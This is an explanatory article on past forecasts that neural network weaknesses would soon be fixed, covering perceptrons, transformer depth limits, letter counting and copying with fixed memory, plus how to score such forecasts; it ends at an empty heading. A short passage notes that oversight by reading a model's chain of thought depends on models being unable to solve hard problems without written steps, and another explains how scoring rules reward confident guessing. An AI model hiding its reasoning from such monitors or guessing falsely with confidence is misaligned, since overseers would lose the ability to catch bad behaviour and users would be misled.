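# Forecasts that a neural network limitation would soon be fixed, and how they turned out

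## Background: how networks read sequences, and why their weaknesses invite forecasts

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so no programmer has to write the rules of the task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are neural networks. Since the 1960s, researchers have kept finding tasks that some kind of network fails at, often ones that a few lines of ordinary software could handle. People tend to respond to these findings with forecasts. Some expect a fix within a year or two, while others expect none because they think the fault lies in the design.

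A network's architecture is the plan, fixed before training, for which parts it has and how information flows between them. An architectural limitation is a failure that people attribute to this plan, and not only to too little data, training or size. That attribution can be wrong, which is one reason these forecasts are hard to judge.

### Repeating a short string

Suppose a user types K7QX and asks a language model to repeat it. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which may be common words, fragments of rare words or single characters. In this example, K, 7, Q and X are one token each. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and outputs an estimated probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next.

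An untrained network has random weights and might give K, the correct first token of the answer, a probability of one in fifty thousand. Gradient descent corrects this in small steps. For each weight, it computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error on the current example, and how steeply. It then adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error and repeats the process on other examples.

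A recurrent network reads the string one token at a time. It has a fixed-size memory, and at each step it combines the old memory with the new token to compute the next one. After the X, the network can use only what its memory has retained of the four tokens, and retaining four tokens is easier than retaining four thousand.

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, keeps every earlier token available and retrieves information from them through an operation called attention. At each position, the network computes a score for every earlier position, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the information from those positions in proportion to their shares. When the model has repeated K7 and is about to produce the next token, nearly the whole share can go to the Q that followed the 7 in the original string. The drawback is that the number of comparisons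 roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length.

Because attention takes so much computation, fixed-size memories are still an alternative. A state space model carries such a memory through K7QX much as a recurrent network does, but it trains quickly because its update rule is simple enough for hardware to process all positions in parallel. Hybrid models combine attention layers, which can access the actual tokens, with fixed-memory layers, which need less computation.

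The network produces each token of the answer in a single forward pass, one run through its layers. The number of layers is constant, which limits how many steps of computation can follow one another within a pass. If the user wants the string reversed and every letter moved three places along the alphabet, one pass per token may not be enough. The model can then write out the reversed string first and shift the letters afterwards, because later passes take everything it has written as input. These written steps are called a chain of thought. With tool use, the model writes a short program, ordinary software runs it, and the result comes back as more tokens. A weakness can therefore disappear in the systems people use (the practical reading of "fixed") while the same architecture still fails in a single forward pass without tools (the strict reading).

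### The perceptron, 1969 to 1986

The best-known early case involves the perceptron, a much simpler machine that the American researcher Frank Rosenblatt pioneered in the 1950s. Minsky and Papert (1969) defined it exactly in *Perceptrons*. A perceptron has a set of fixed detectors, each of which examines part of the input and outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the detectors.

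When each detector receives one input, the smallest task such a machine cannot do is "exclusive or" (XOR), which requires a yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold be θ. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the answer must be no, so θ is at least 0. Each input alone must produce a yes, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. More training cannot help, because no suitable weights exist.

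Minsky and Papert used the same kind of argument on pictures. One of their tasks was to decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Each detector covers only a small patch, and the figure is several times longer than any patch. The proof compares four versions of the figure that differ only at the two ends. The figure is connected if exactly one end is altered, and in separate pieces if neither or both are. No detector covers both ends, so altering one end changes the perceptron's sum by the same amount whether or not the other end is altered. To classify these versions correctly, each alteration alone must raise the sum above the threshold. Both together then raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies a disconnected figure as connected.

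Even if detectors can take input from points scattered anywhere in the picture, some would each need many hundreds of points on a 100 by 100 grid to overcome the weakness. Yet detectors that take only three points each are enough to tell whether a figure is convex, since any dent shows up as a point outside the figure that lies between two points inside it. The weakness was specific to certain tasks, and it was hard to tell by intuition which ones. The book also reports that, in practice, perceptrons did well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and that a larger machine or a longer run usually brought little improvement.

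All these proofs concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert knew that an extra layer of units between input and output, now called a hidden layer, removes the obstacle in principle. For XOR, one hidden unit is enough. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the sum that reaches the output, so two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off. But nobody had a dependable procedure for finding such weights by training.

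*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) closely examines the book's few sentences on whether anyone would find one. Minsky and Papert stated an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this judgement, and said somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem, a proof that training will arrive at a correct solution. Olazaran regards these qualifications as an insurance policy against later developments. The forecast is hard to score because of these qualifications and because it has no date and no test of what "sterile" would mean.

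Other researchers accepted the mathematics but drew a different conclusion. Block, an ally of Rosenblatt, objected in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. The engineer Bernard Widrow, who had built his own networks, told Olazaran that the results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had been studying. But Widrow had by then moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had given up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Much of the pessimism came before Minsky and Papert's book, and their theorems then gave it authority. This timing counts against the popular story, repeated in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), that the book caused most people to abandon the field.

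The missing procedure became widely known seventeen years later. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, described what is now called backpropagation, which two other researchers had reached independently in similar forms. The difficulty with a hidden unit is that the training examples contain no correct value for it, so its error is undefined. Backpropagation derives one from the units that it feeds. After a forward pass, the procedure computes an error signal δ for each output unit and then works backwards, layer by layer, with the rule

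δⱼ = f′(netⱼ) × Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ

Here wₖⱼ is the weight of the connection from hidden unit j to a later unit k, and f′(netⱼ) is the slope of unit j's response at its current total input. The formula assigns each hidden unit responsibility for later errors in proportion to its influence on them. Each weight changes by the product of a small constant, the error signal of the unit it leads into, and the output of the unit it comes from. This is gradient descent, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one. The perceptron's sharp threshold has no usable slope, so Rumelhart and colleagues replaced it with a smooth S-shaped curve.

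Networks trained in this way solved XOR in hundreds of runs and got stuck in only two. For inputs of two to eight bits, they also learned to tell whether the number of active inputs was odd, a task called parity that Minsky and Papert had discussed at length. The chapter also covers recurrent networks, treating each time step as another layer with the same weights. One experiment is close to the task of repeating K7QX. The network received two letters in sequence, then had to produce two digits for each letter, in order and without further input. For example, the correct output for AB was 1223. After training on 20 of the 25 possible pairs, the network completed four of the other five correctly, and all five in a second run from different starting weights. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that the pessimism of 1969 had been "misplaced".

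The theorems still hold. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights and one input per detector cannot compute XOR. The forecast failed because it was about machines the proofs did not cover, and its only support there was that nobody had yet found a way to train them. According to the 1986 chapter, the old machine can also solve XOR without a new layer if somebody supplies a third input that is on whenever the first two both are. Rumelhart and colleagues still lacked the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. They could not guarantee that training would succeed, but in their experience it nearly always did.

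Practical results took much longer than the demonstration. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer machines were the heart of the approach, but he still thought the story of powerful new networks was "seriously exaggerated". One XOR network had needed 2,232 presentations to learn four cases, and Papert asked whether people should be more impressed that it learned or that it learned so slowly. Olazaran quotes the vision researcher Tomaso Poggio, who in the same year saw "a good possibility" that neural networks would end up like perceptrons. Limited computing power was a large part of the problem. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces the computer scientist Peter Norvig's recollection of building a network as a graduate student in the early 1980s. It learned XOR, then ran for two days on its first real problem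 without converging, and the students went back to other methods.

A deep network trained by backpropagation first beat the best existing systems at image recognition in 2012, 26 years after the 1986 chapter. MIT Technology Review credits the growth of computing power. An enthusiast who promised in 1986 that multilayer networks would soon master real images would have been right about the method but decades too early. Poggio's doubts looked reasonable for more than twenty years, until the 2012 result.

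### What depends on such forecasts

Estimates of when AI systems will match skilled people at most work often depend on whether some present weakness will last. A forecaster who thinks the weakness is inherent in the architecture will add the years needed to find, test and scale a replacement, while one who expects more training to remove it will add almost none. Safety plans can also depend on a weakness lasting. Overseers who hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought are relying on the model being unable to solve hard problems without written steps. An investor in chips built around attention is betting that no cheaper design will replace attention.

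Such stakes also influence the forecasts. Papert acknowledged that some hostility lay behind the work on perceptrons, along with a belief that neural networks were using up money and effort to little purpose. He also said that funding rewarded researchers for claiming that their results would apply well beyond the task at hand. The later success of neural networks added another bias. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* attributes this overconfidence partly to long experience of being told that networks could not do something and then proving the sceptics wrong. The essay argues that people with this history are quick to dismiss the next objection, even when the obstacle is of a different kind. In predicting crime or job performance, for example, more examples probably won't help much, according to the essay.

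That warning about one group is fair, but sceptics have been wrong too. In September 2017 MIT Technology Review raised the possibility that researchers had got nearly all they could out of backpropagation and that progress might level off. The transformer had appeared three months earlier. Its developers trained it by backpropagation, and the language models built on it brought rapid progress. Also in September 2017, Bottou (2017) suggested in *Foreword*, written for a reissue of *Perceptrons*, that Minsky and Papert had understood something that was probably still missing from deep learning research. That remains possible, even though their best-known forecast failed.

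A forecaster cannot learn how often such reversals happen from one famous example. That requires a base rate, the share of comparable past forecasts that came true, and the count has to include the forecasts nobody talks about.

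## Stating the forecast so that it can be scored

Calculating a base rate requires a list of forecasts that each turned out true or false, and most forecasts about neural networks are too vague to include. Suppose somebody posts an example of a chatbot losing track of who is in which room, and somebody else replies that this will be patched soon. If the next model handles that example but fails on a longer one, both can say they were right.

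A forecast needs a clear test as well as a date. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) recalls Marvin Minsky's forecast from the 1970s of a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky said the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. No machine of that period came close, so the forecast clearly failed. If one had come close, people could have argued for years about whether what it did counted as playing office politics.

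### Four things to settle in advance

A forecaster has to specify the task and the passing score, which systems count, which kinds of fix are allowed, and the date. A recent experiment shows how much depends on each choice. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave ten language models documents that place five people in rooms and then list up to 1,000 swaps, each between two people. The models had to name everyone's final room. Three of the ten did this correctly for all five of the longest documents, using written reasoning but no tools.

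*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which appeared in the same month, suggests that the best models still can't keep track of changing situations, despite the result above. Its benchmark consists of updates to variables, as in a computer program. The easiest problems set each variable once, and slightly harder ones overwrite old values. The next level changes a variable by reference to itself, for example by adding 3, and the hardest problems copy or swap values between variables. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on setting and overwriting. On self-reference and swaps they got worse as the sequences grew longer, and they scored close to zero on the hardest problems. Lee's room swaps are also of the hardest kind. A forecast that models would "track state" by the end of 2026 therefore looks true on one test and false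 on the other, so it needs to name a test and a sequence length.

The threshold should specify what is being counted as well as the number. Lee counted a document as correct only if all five rooms were right. An average over people would be more lenient. The answer "nobody moved", which requires no reading, gets 1.4 of the five people right on average at 1,000 swaps, and three of the models scored below that. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) measured the percentage of correct symbols in each output. A network that gets each symbol right 95% of the time, independently of the others, produces a fully correct output of 20 symbols only 36% of the time.

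The number of trials limits how high a success rate a test can confirm. A system with success rate r passes n independent trials in a row with probability rⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r = 0.05^(1/n), the lower bound on the success rate after a perfect score, at the usual 95% confidence. The bound is only 55% for five documents out of five, and just over 99% for 299 out of 299. Lee ran a test of 299 trials on a small model combined with separate software, and the combined system passed them all. In a repeat on a new machine it passed 298, and the one failure lowered the bound to 98.4%, below Lee's target of 99%.

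The choice of systems matters just as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five 1,000-swap documents, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models solved none. The claim "AI can do this" is therefore true only if it refers to the best model rather than the typical one. Delétang and colleagues trained each network from ten random starting points and reported the best result, because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the task at all. Someone relying on a single trained network would care more about the average.

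The meaning of a forecast can depend entirely on which fixes count. In another part of Lee's experiment, the models only had to list which two people swapped on each line, and a simple program then applied the swaps in order. All seven models that Lee tested this way at every length solved every document, including the four that had solved none of the longest ones alone. But a text-search pattern and a small program also solved every document without a language model. If every fix counts, ordinary software could have made this forecast true decades ago. Anyone enforcing a rule against written steps also has to check the token counts, because GPT-6 Luna still produced a median of 3,431 reasoning tokens per long document when Lee set it to its lowest reasoning level.

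A forecast that something will never happen has no deadline, so a check can show only that it has failed or that it has not failed yet. Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific capability that would change their mind if a model showed it. Carlini had done this around 2021, expecting that models trained to predict the next token would not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. The forecast was specific enough to check, and Carlini later admitted it was wrong.

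With these choices made, "this will be patched soon" might become a forecast that anyone with access to the models can check: by 31 December 2027, at least one publicly available language model will correctly name all five final rooms in each of 299 new documents with 1,000 swaps each, using any amount of written reasoning but no tools.

### Two readings of "fixed" and four verdicts

Many disputes about past forecasts come from different readings of the word "fixed". Under the strict reading, the same architecture must do the task without tools, using one forward pass for each token of the answer and writing nothing else. A larger network or better training data is acceptable, since neither changes the architecture. The practical reading accepts any method, as long as the systems people use do the task reliably.

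The two readings together give four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Strict reading | Practical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed under both | Meets the threshold | Meets the threshold |
| Fixed only in practice | Misses the threshold | Meets the threshold |
| Reduced | Misses it, or meets it only in a laboratory | Clear improvement, but below the threshold |
| Not fixed | Misses the threshold | No clear improvement |

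Lee gives an unusually clear example of how the readings differ. The task was to apply a list of permutations, or reorderings, of five items one after another. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, combined two permutations correctly in 3 of 100 tests when it had to answer at once. When it could write out intermediate steps, it succeeded in 96 of 100, and it also solved every test with 8, 16 or 32 permutations. With 256, it got the whole sequence of states right in only one of four tests. At a 90% threshold, the limitation counts as "fixed only in practice" for this model at 32 permutations and "reduced" at 256.

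The same scheme works for older cases. The perceptron's failure at "exclusive or" is fixed only in practice, by a change in architecture that added a hidden layer. Every verdict needs a date, because in 1970 this one would have been "not fixed".

### Why the network fails

The second step in judging a forecast is to find the cause of the network's failure, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Most failures have one of five causes. The network may have too little memory for the task, as when a recurrent network has to copy a string that its fixed-size memory cannot hold. It may be unable to compute the answer whatever its weights are (an expressivity bound). Suitable weights may exist, but training may fail to find them. The input may be encoded in a way that hides what the task is about. Or training may reward the wrong behaviour.

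A failure can have several of these causes at once, but simple comparisons often narrow them down. When Lee gave a smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights, a single permutation to read, it was right in 296 of 299 tests. With two permutations, it was right in 2 of 299. The model could evidently read the input, so the difficulty lay in combining the permutations.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

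Theorists have studied the limits of what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines TC⁰ as the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve under two conditions. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same for every input length. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and all gates except NOT can take any number of inputs.

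A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, because it has a fixed number of layers. To prove this, theorists replace every operation in a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Attention has to average information over many positions, which circuits of MAJORITY gates can do at constant depth. The whole circuit is therefore deeper than the transformer by only a constant factor. The proof assumes that the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input length. About 20 bits are enough to number a million positions.

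Room swaps seem to require more depth as the list grows, because their order matters. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cai are in rooms 1, 2 and 3. If Ann and Ben swap first, and then Ben and Cai, Ann ends up in room 2. In the opposite order, she ends up in room 3. A circuit can save depth by combining consecutive swaps in pairs, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with depth that grows this way, as the logarithm of the input length, and with at most two inputs per gate.

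Some kinds of tracking have a shortcut. If only two people ever swap rooms, their final positions depend only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a constant-depth circuit with MAJORITY gates can compute. Constant-depth shortcuts exist for up to four people, but nobody knows of one for five. In 1989 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if a transformer could do this in one pass for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

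Most theorists believe TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. The theorem that rules out tracking five people in one pass depends on this assumption, which Lee still described as a conjecture in November 2026. Later that month Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a major result about circuits that add and multiply. But in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that this result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Widely trusted assumptions about hardness can also turn out false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, today's networks would still make the same mistakes, but the theorem could no longer explain them.

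Even if the assumption is true, forecasters can easily read too much into the bound. It rules out a single network that is correct at every length, but a particular network could still be correct on every list that anyone will give it. Lee also notes that the bound does not establish the cause of errors on inputs of limited length. Qwen's failure with two permutations is an example. Five items have 120 possible orders, so there are only 14,400 possible pairs, and a network of fixed depth could in principle store the answer to each. The model usually repeated the latest permutation instead of combining it with the one before. More training might well correct that without changing the architecture.

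### How written steps lift the bound

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth, because each written token leads to another pass through the layers. If the model writes down everyone's room after each swap, the next pass only has to find the latest list and apply one more swap, which a fixed number of layers can do. A thousand swaps then require about a thousand written lists.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of chain-of-thought steps affects what a transformer can compute. The transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but if it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can track any finite-state system, including permutations of five items. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains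 a similar result. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows this way. Their proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slightly more general version of a standard component.

The forecast that transformers could never get past a fixed number of reasoning steps is wrong if it refers to transformers as they are used in practice, though the theorem behind it still holds for a single forward pass. Carlini lists finite computational depth among the supposed limits of language models and calls it "already partly wrong" for this reason.

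The theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that so many passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. For 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens, or about 28 per swap. Letting it list the swaps for an outside program cut the median time from 136 seconds to 10, and the average cost by more than half.

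Changing the architecture is another way around the limitation. A looped transformer sends its output back through the same layers several times, so its depth can grow without any written text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such a network can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. Recurrent memory alone is not enough. S4 and Mamba, two well-known state space models, have the same TC⁰ bound as the transformer, according to Lee. A version of Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, can represent every finite tracking task. But networks with recurrent layers that were trained on the hardest problems in the variable-assignment benchmark had only limited success on longer sequences.

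### When suitable weights exist but training does not find them

The clearest evidence that a network's failure is a failure to learn is a set of hand-built weights that does the task. Minsky and Papert had similar evidence for "exclusive or" in 1969, since they knew that a hidden layer would be enough. Whether transformers' trouble with long multiplication is also a failure to learn is a similar question.

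Training many networks without success is weaker evidence. Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks and found that some architectures never handled longer inputs, even with much more data and time. They note that gradient descent can miss a solution that the architecture can represent. A failure in all ten training runs might therefore be due to the architecture, the training procedure or both.

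*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the totals. The language closely matches what one mathematical model of the transformer can represent. Two different programs can agree on every short input and disagree only on a very long one. The paper proves that no computable formula based on the programs' size can give the length of examples needed to tell them apart. So no learning procedure that always finishes can identify every such program perfectly, even when the programs correspond to transformers with only two layers.

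This is a worst-case result, and many useful rules are much easier to learn. For one-layer programs, for instance, fairly short examples are enough to learn whether a string contains more a's than b's. A proof that suitable weights exist is encouraging for a forecaster, but it does not show when the limitation will be fixed. Backpropagation became widely known 17 years after *Perceptrons*, and nobody could have calculated that delay from the mathematics.

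### Counting letters that arrive as tokens

In 2024 users widely shared examples of chatbots counting two r's in "strawberry". A language model receives tokens, not letters. If the word arrives as "straw" and "berry", then to count the r's the network needs to have learned from other text which letters each piece contains. The error was therefore not proof that the models could not count, though people often took it that way.

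A network with a fixed number of layers can easily count to three. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) includes the long-known result that circuits of constant depth can count how often a letter occurs, up to a fixed limit. To test whether the input format causes the errors, one can give the model the same word with its letters separated, so that each becomes a token. If the errors disappear, the format was the main problem.

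The verdict depends on how the problem is worked around. A model can spell the word out before counting, or write a one-line program that counts correctly if the model copies the word correctly. Either method supports at most "fixed only in practice", and only for systems that use it reliably without a reminder from the user. Developers could also split all text into single characters. If a token contains four characters on average, this makes sequences four times as long and requires about sixteen times as many comparisons in attention, which is a lot of extra computation for better spelling.

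A correct answer about "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters, because the example is famous and models may have seen the answer in training. To pass the strict test, a model would have to count letters in rare or invented words, without writing out steps and with the words split into the usual tokens. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust a chatbot with a crossword can use a more lenient test.

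### When training rewards the wrong answer

A network can also fail because it has learned what its training rewarded. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Training on such scores encourages guessing, which is one proposed explanation of why models state falsehoods with confidence. A larger network trained on the same scores may guess better but still not answer "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

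Blaming the training objective can also be a mistake, as it was in Carlini's failed 2021 forecast. Carlini thought that predicting the next token was too simple a goal to produce long coherent text or any internal model of the world. Researchers can test such a diagnosis by changing the reward, keeping the architecture the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### Scoring a probability

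Once the claim is precise and its likely cause is known, the forecaster can give it a probability. A standard way to score probabilities comes from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a single yes-or-no claim, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to a false claim scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who gave it 0.6 scores 0.36. If the claim had come true, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore gains 0.15 if the claim is true and loses 0.45 if it is false, so it pays only when the real chance is above 75%.

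The best strategy is to state the probability one actually believes. If claims of some kind come true with frequency q, a forecaster who always says p has an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecaster, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. Suppose six out of ten promised fixes arrive on time. A forecaster who says 0.6 every time gets an average score of 0.24, and one who says 0.9 gets 0.33. The second forecaster is right more often than not but still does worse than someone who says 0.5 every time, who gets 0.25.

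Scoring requires a yes-or-no outcome, so forecasters should give the two readings separate probabilities. Suppose someone gives a repair a probability of 0.8 under the practical reading and 0.2 under the strict one, and the verdict is "fixed only in practice". Both forecasts then score 0.04. If the same person had given only an 80% chance of a fix, the score would be 0.04 or 0.64, depending on who decided afterwards what "fixed" meant. Most forecasts in the historical record include no probability. Words such as "soon" and "surely" do not convert reliably into numbers, so those forecasts can only count as right or wrong.

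## Copying a sequence from memory

In a copying task, a network receives a string of tokens, such as K7QX, followed by a marker, and has to reproduce the string in the same order. Ordinary software does this in one line of code, but recurrent networks have had trouble with it since the 1990s. Several papers have reported that a new design solved the problem. Most were accurate about their own experiments, but the networks in those experiments usually had very little to remember.

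Some of the experiments tested the easier task of recalling one item. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) gives the input "a c b d e c" as an example. The last letter, c, is a keyword, and the correct answer is b, the letter that followed c the first time. Researchers call this the induction heads task, after the parts of a transformer that do it.

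The two tasks need very different amounts of memory. Suppose the vocabulary has 16 tokens, so each takes 4 bits. To recall one item, a network can keep a table of which token last followed each of the 16. The table takes 64 bits, however long the text is. To copy a random text, the network needs 4 more bits for every token.

### How many strings a fixed memory can tell apart

A recurrent network with b bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. Once it has read the string, its output depends only on that state. The tokens it writes feed back into it, but they came from the same state. Two strings that leave the memory in the same state therefore lead to the same output, which is wrong for at least one of them. So the network can copy at most 2ᵇ strings correctly. An alphabet of D symbols allows Dⁿ strings of length n, and if all of these are equally likely,

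probability of a correct copy ≤ 2ᵇ / Dⁿ

Each symbol from an alphabet of 32 takes 5 bits, so a string of 200 symbols exactly fills a memory of 1,000 bits. The bound is then 1, so perfect copying is possible. With 201 symbols, the network can succeed at most one time in 32, and with 202 at most one time in 1,024.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this bound for every network with a fixed-size memory, regardless of how many weights it has or how much it computes at each step, so no future training method can overcome it. Unlike the theorem about tracking room swaps in a single pass, this result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

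The bound is high, though. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a memory of 1,000 numbers, at 32 bits each, has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Ordinary text takes up less room than random strings because it is partly predictable. If a network with that much memory fails to copy 30 letters, the cause must be something other than capacity.

### Reports of success, 1996 to 2017

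The first obstacle was training. Backpropagation sends the error signal back through every time step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps, so training can hardly connect an output to something the network read long before. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, avoids this with special memory cells that change by addition:

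new content = old content + gate × new input

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current situation. While the gate is at 0, the cell's content doesn't change, and the error signal passes back through the cell without shrinking.

In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) reported that LSTM could solve a problem that no other recurrent network they knew of could solve. They also found that the problems in several earlier papers were trivial, because trying random weights solved them faster than the methods those papers promoted.

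Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own tests were harder, but none involved copying long strings. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) reported success on a test where the network had to retain a single symbol across gaps of 1,000 steps. In another test, it had to report the order of three widely separated symbols, each either X or Y, which requires remembering three bits. They added that an LSTM could "in principle" deal with an unlimited number of states. That would be true if each cell could store a number with unlimited precision, but computers use a fixed number of bits.

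Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, tested copying directly. They trained networks on sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit items and then tried longer ones. The LSTM copied up to 20 items almost perfectly but failed beyond that, and the longer the sequence, the fewer items it got right before its first mistake. Thirty items contain 240 bits, and the LSTM's 768 units, in three layers, could hold about 24,000 at 32 bits each, so it did not fail for lack of room. It had apparently learned something that worked only for the lengths it was trained on.

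The Neural Turing Machine adds a separate memory to the network, a table with 128 rows of 20 numbers. The network reads from it using a form of attention over the rows instead of over earlier tokens. It can attend to rows with particular content or shift its attention by one row. After training on the copy task, it wrote each item into the next row, went back to the first row, and read the rows in order, much as a programmer would have done.

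Without further training, the Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 10, 20, 30 and 50 items with very few mistakes. At 120 items it made a few small errors and repeated one item, which pushed everything after it one place back. A score for whole sequences would count that as a failure, though nearly all the content was there. The smaller version of the Neural Turing Machine had 17,162 weights, compared with about 1.35 million for the LSTM.

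Graves and colleagues concluded that their machine could learn simple algorithms and use them to "generalise well outside its training regime". This held for copying sequences of up to 128 items, after which the machine overwrote earlier rows of its memory. A follow-up report with the same main title, *Neural Turing Machines* (2016), also found accurate copying at up to 120 items. But it describes the machines as hard to train and says they scale poorly, because every access involves the whole memory.

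Another line of work kept the single fixed memory and made it last longer. In a unitary recurrent network, each step multiplies the memory vector by a matrix that can rotate it but cannot change its length, so signals neither fade nor explode. Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported that this network could "completely solve" the copying memory problem, in which it read ten symbols, waited 100 to 500 steps, and then reproduced them. The LSTM did better than a strategy without memory only when the wait was 100 steps.

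Each of the ten symbols was one of eight kinds, so the string contained just 30 bits. *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) extended the delay to 2,000 steps but kept the string at ten symbols. Even the delay was easier to handle than it looked, because its length was fixed. According to *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies* (2019), one network of this family worked like a fixed clock. When the delay varied, gated networks such as the LSTM did better than a similar design without gates.

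In *Rotational Unit of Memory*, Dangovski, Jing and Soljačić (2017) reported another recurrent network that learned the copying memory task "completely". But they also wrote that recurrent networks in general still had a limited ability to handle long-term memory, and that the most successful applications got around this with attention.

### Attention removes the limit, and state space models bring it back

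With attention, a network's memory grows with the string, so b is not fixed and the bound no longer applies, but copying can still fail for other reasons. In *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, Wang (2023) trained recurrent networks on strings of 6 to 15 letters and tested them on strings of up to 30. Attention made learning faster and more reliable, but the networks still had trouble with lengths that were not in the training data.

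Later in 2023, models with a fixed-size memory again looked like a serious alternative to transformers. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a state space model that predicted text as well as transformers twice its size. Gu and Dao wrote that it could "extrapolate solutions indefinitely long" on tasks "such as copying and induction heads". Taken literally, this is impossible for copying, because a fixed-size memory can't store an arbitrarily long sequence.

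The experiments tested less than the wording suggested. One was selective copying, in which the tokens to remember are scattered at random among filler. Older state space models update their memory the same way whatever the current token is, so they cannot skip the filler. Mamba, whose update depends on the token, reached 99.8% accuracy, while a network with the older kind of layer reached 18.3%.

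The claim about length came from the other experiment, in which the model had to recall one item. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens, and its recall was still perfect at 1,048,576. With their vocabulary of 16 tokens, a table of 64 bits is enough for this task at any length. They acknowledged the trade-off, writing that recurrent models are efficient because their memory is finite, but only as effective as their compression of the text allows.

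### Transformers and Mamba on the same copying tests

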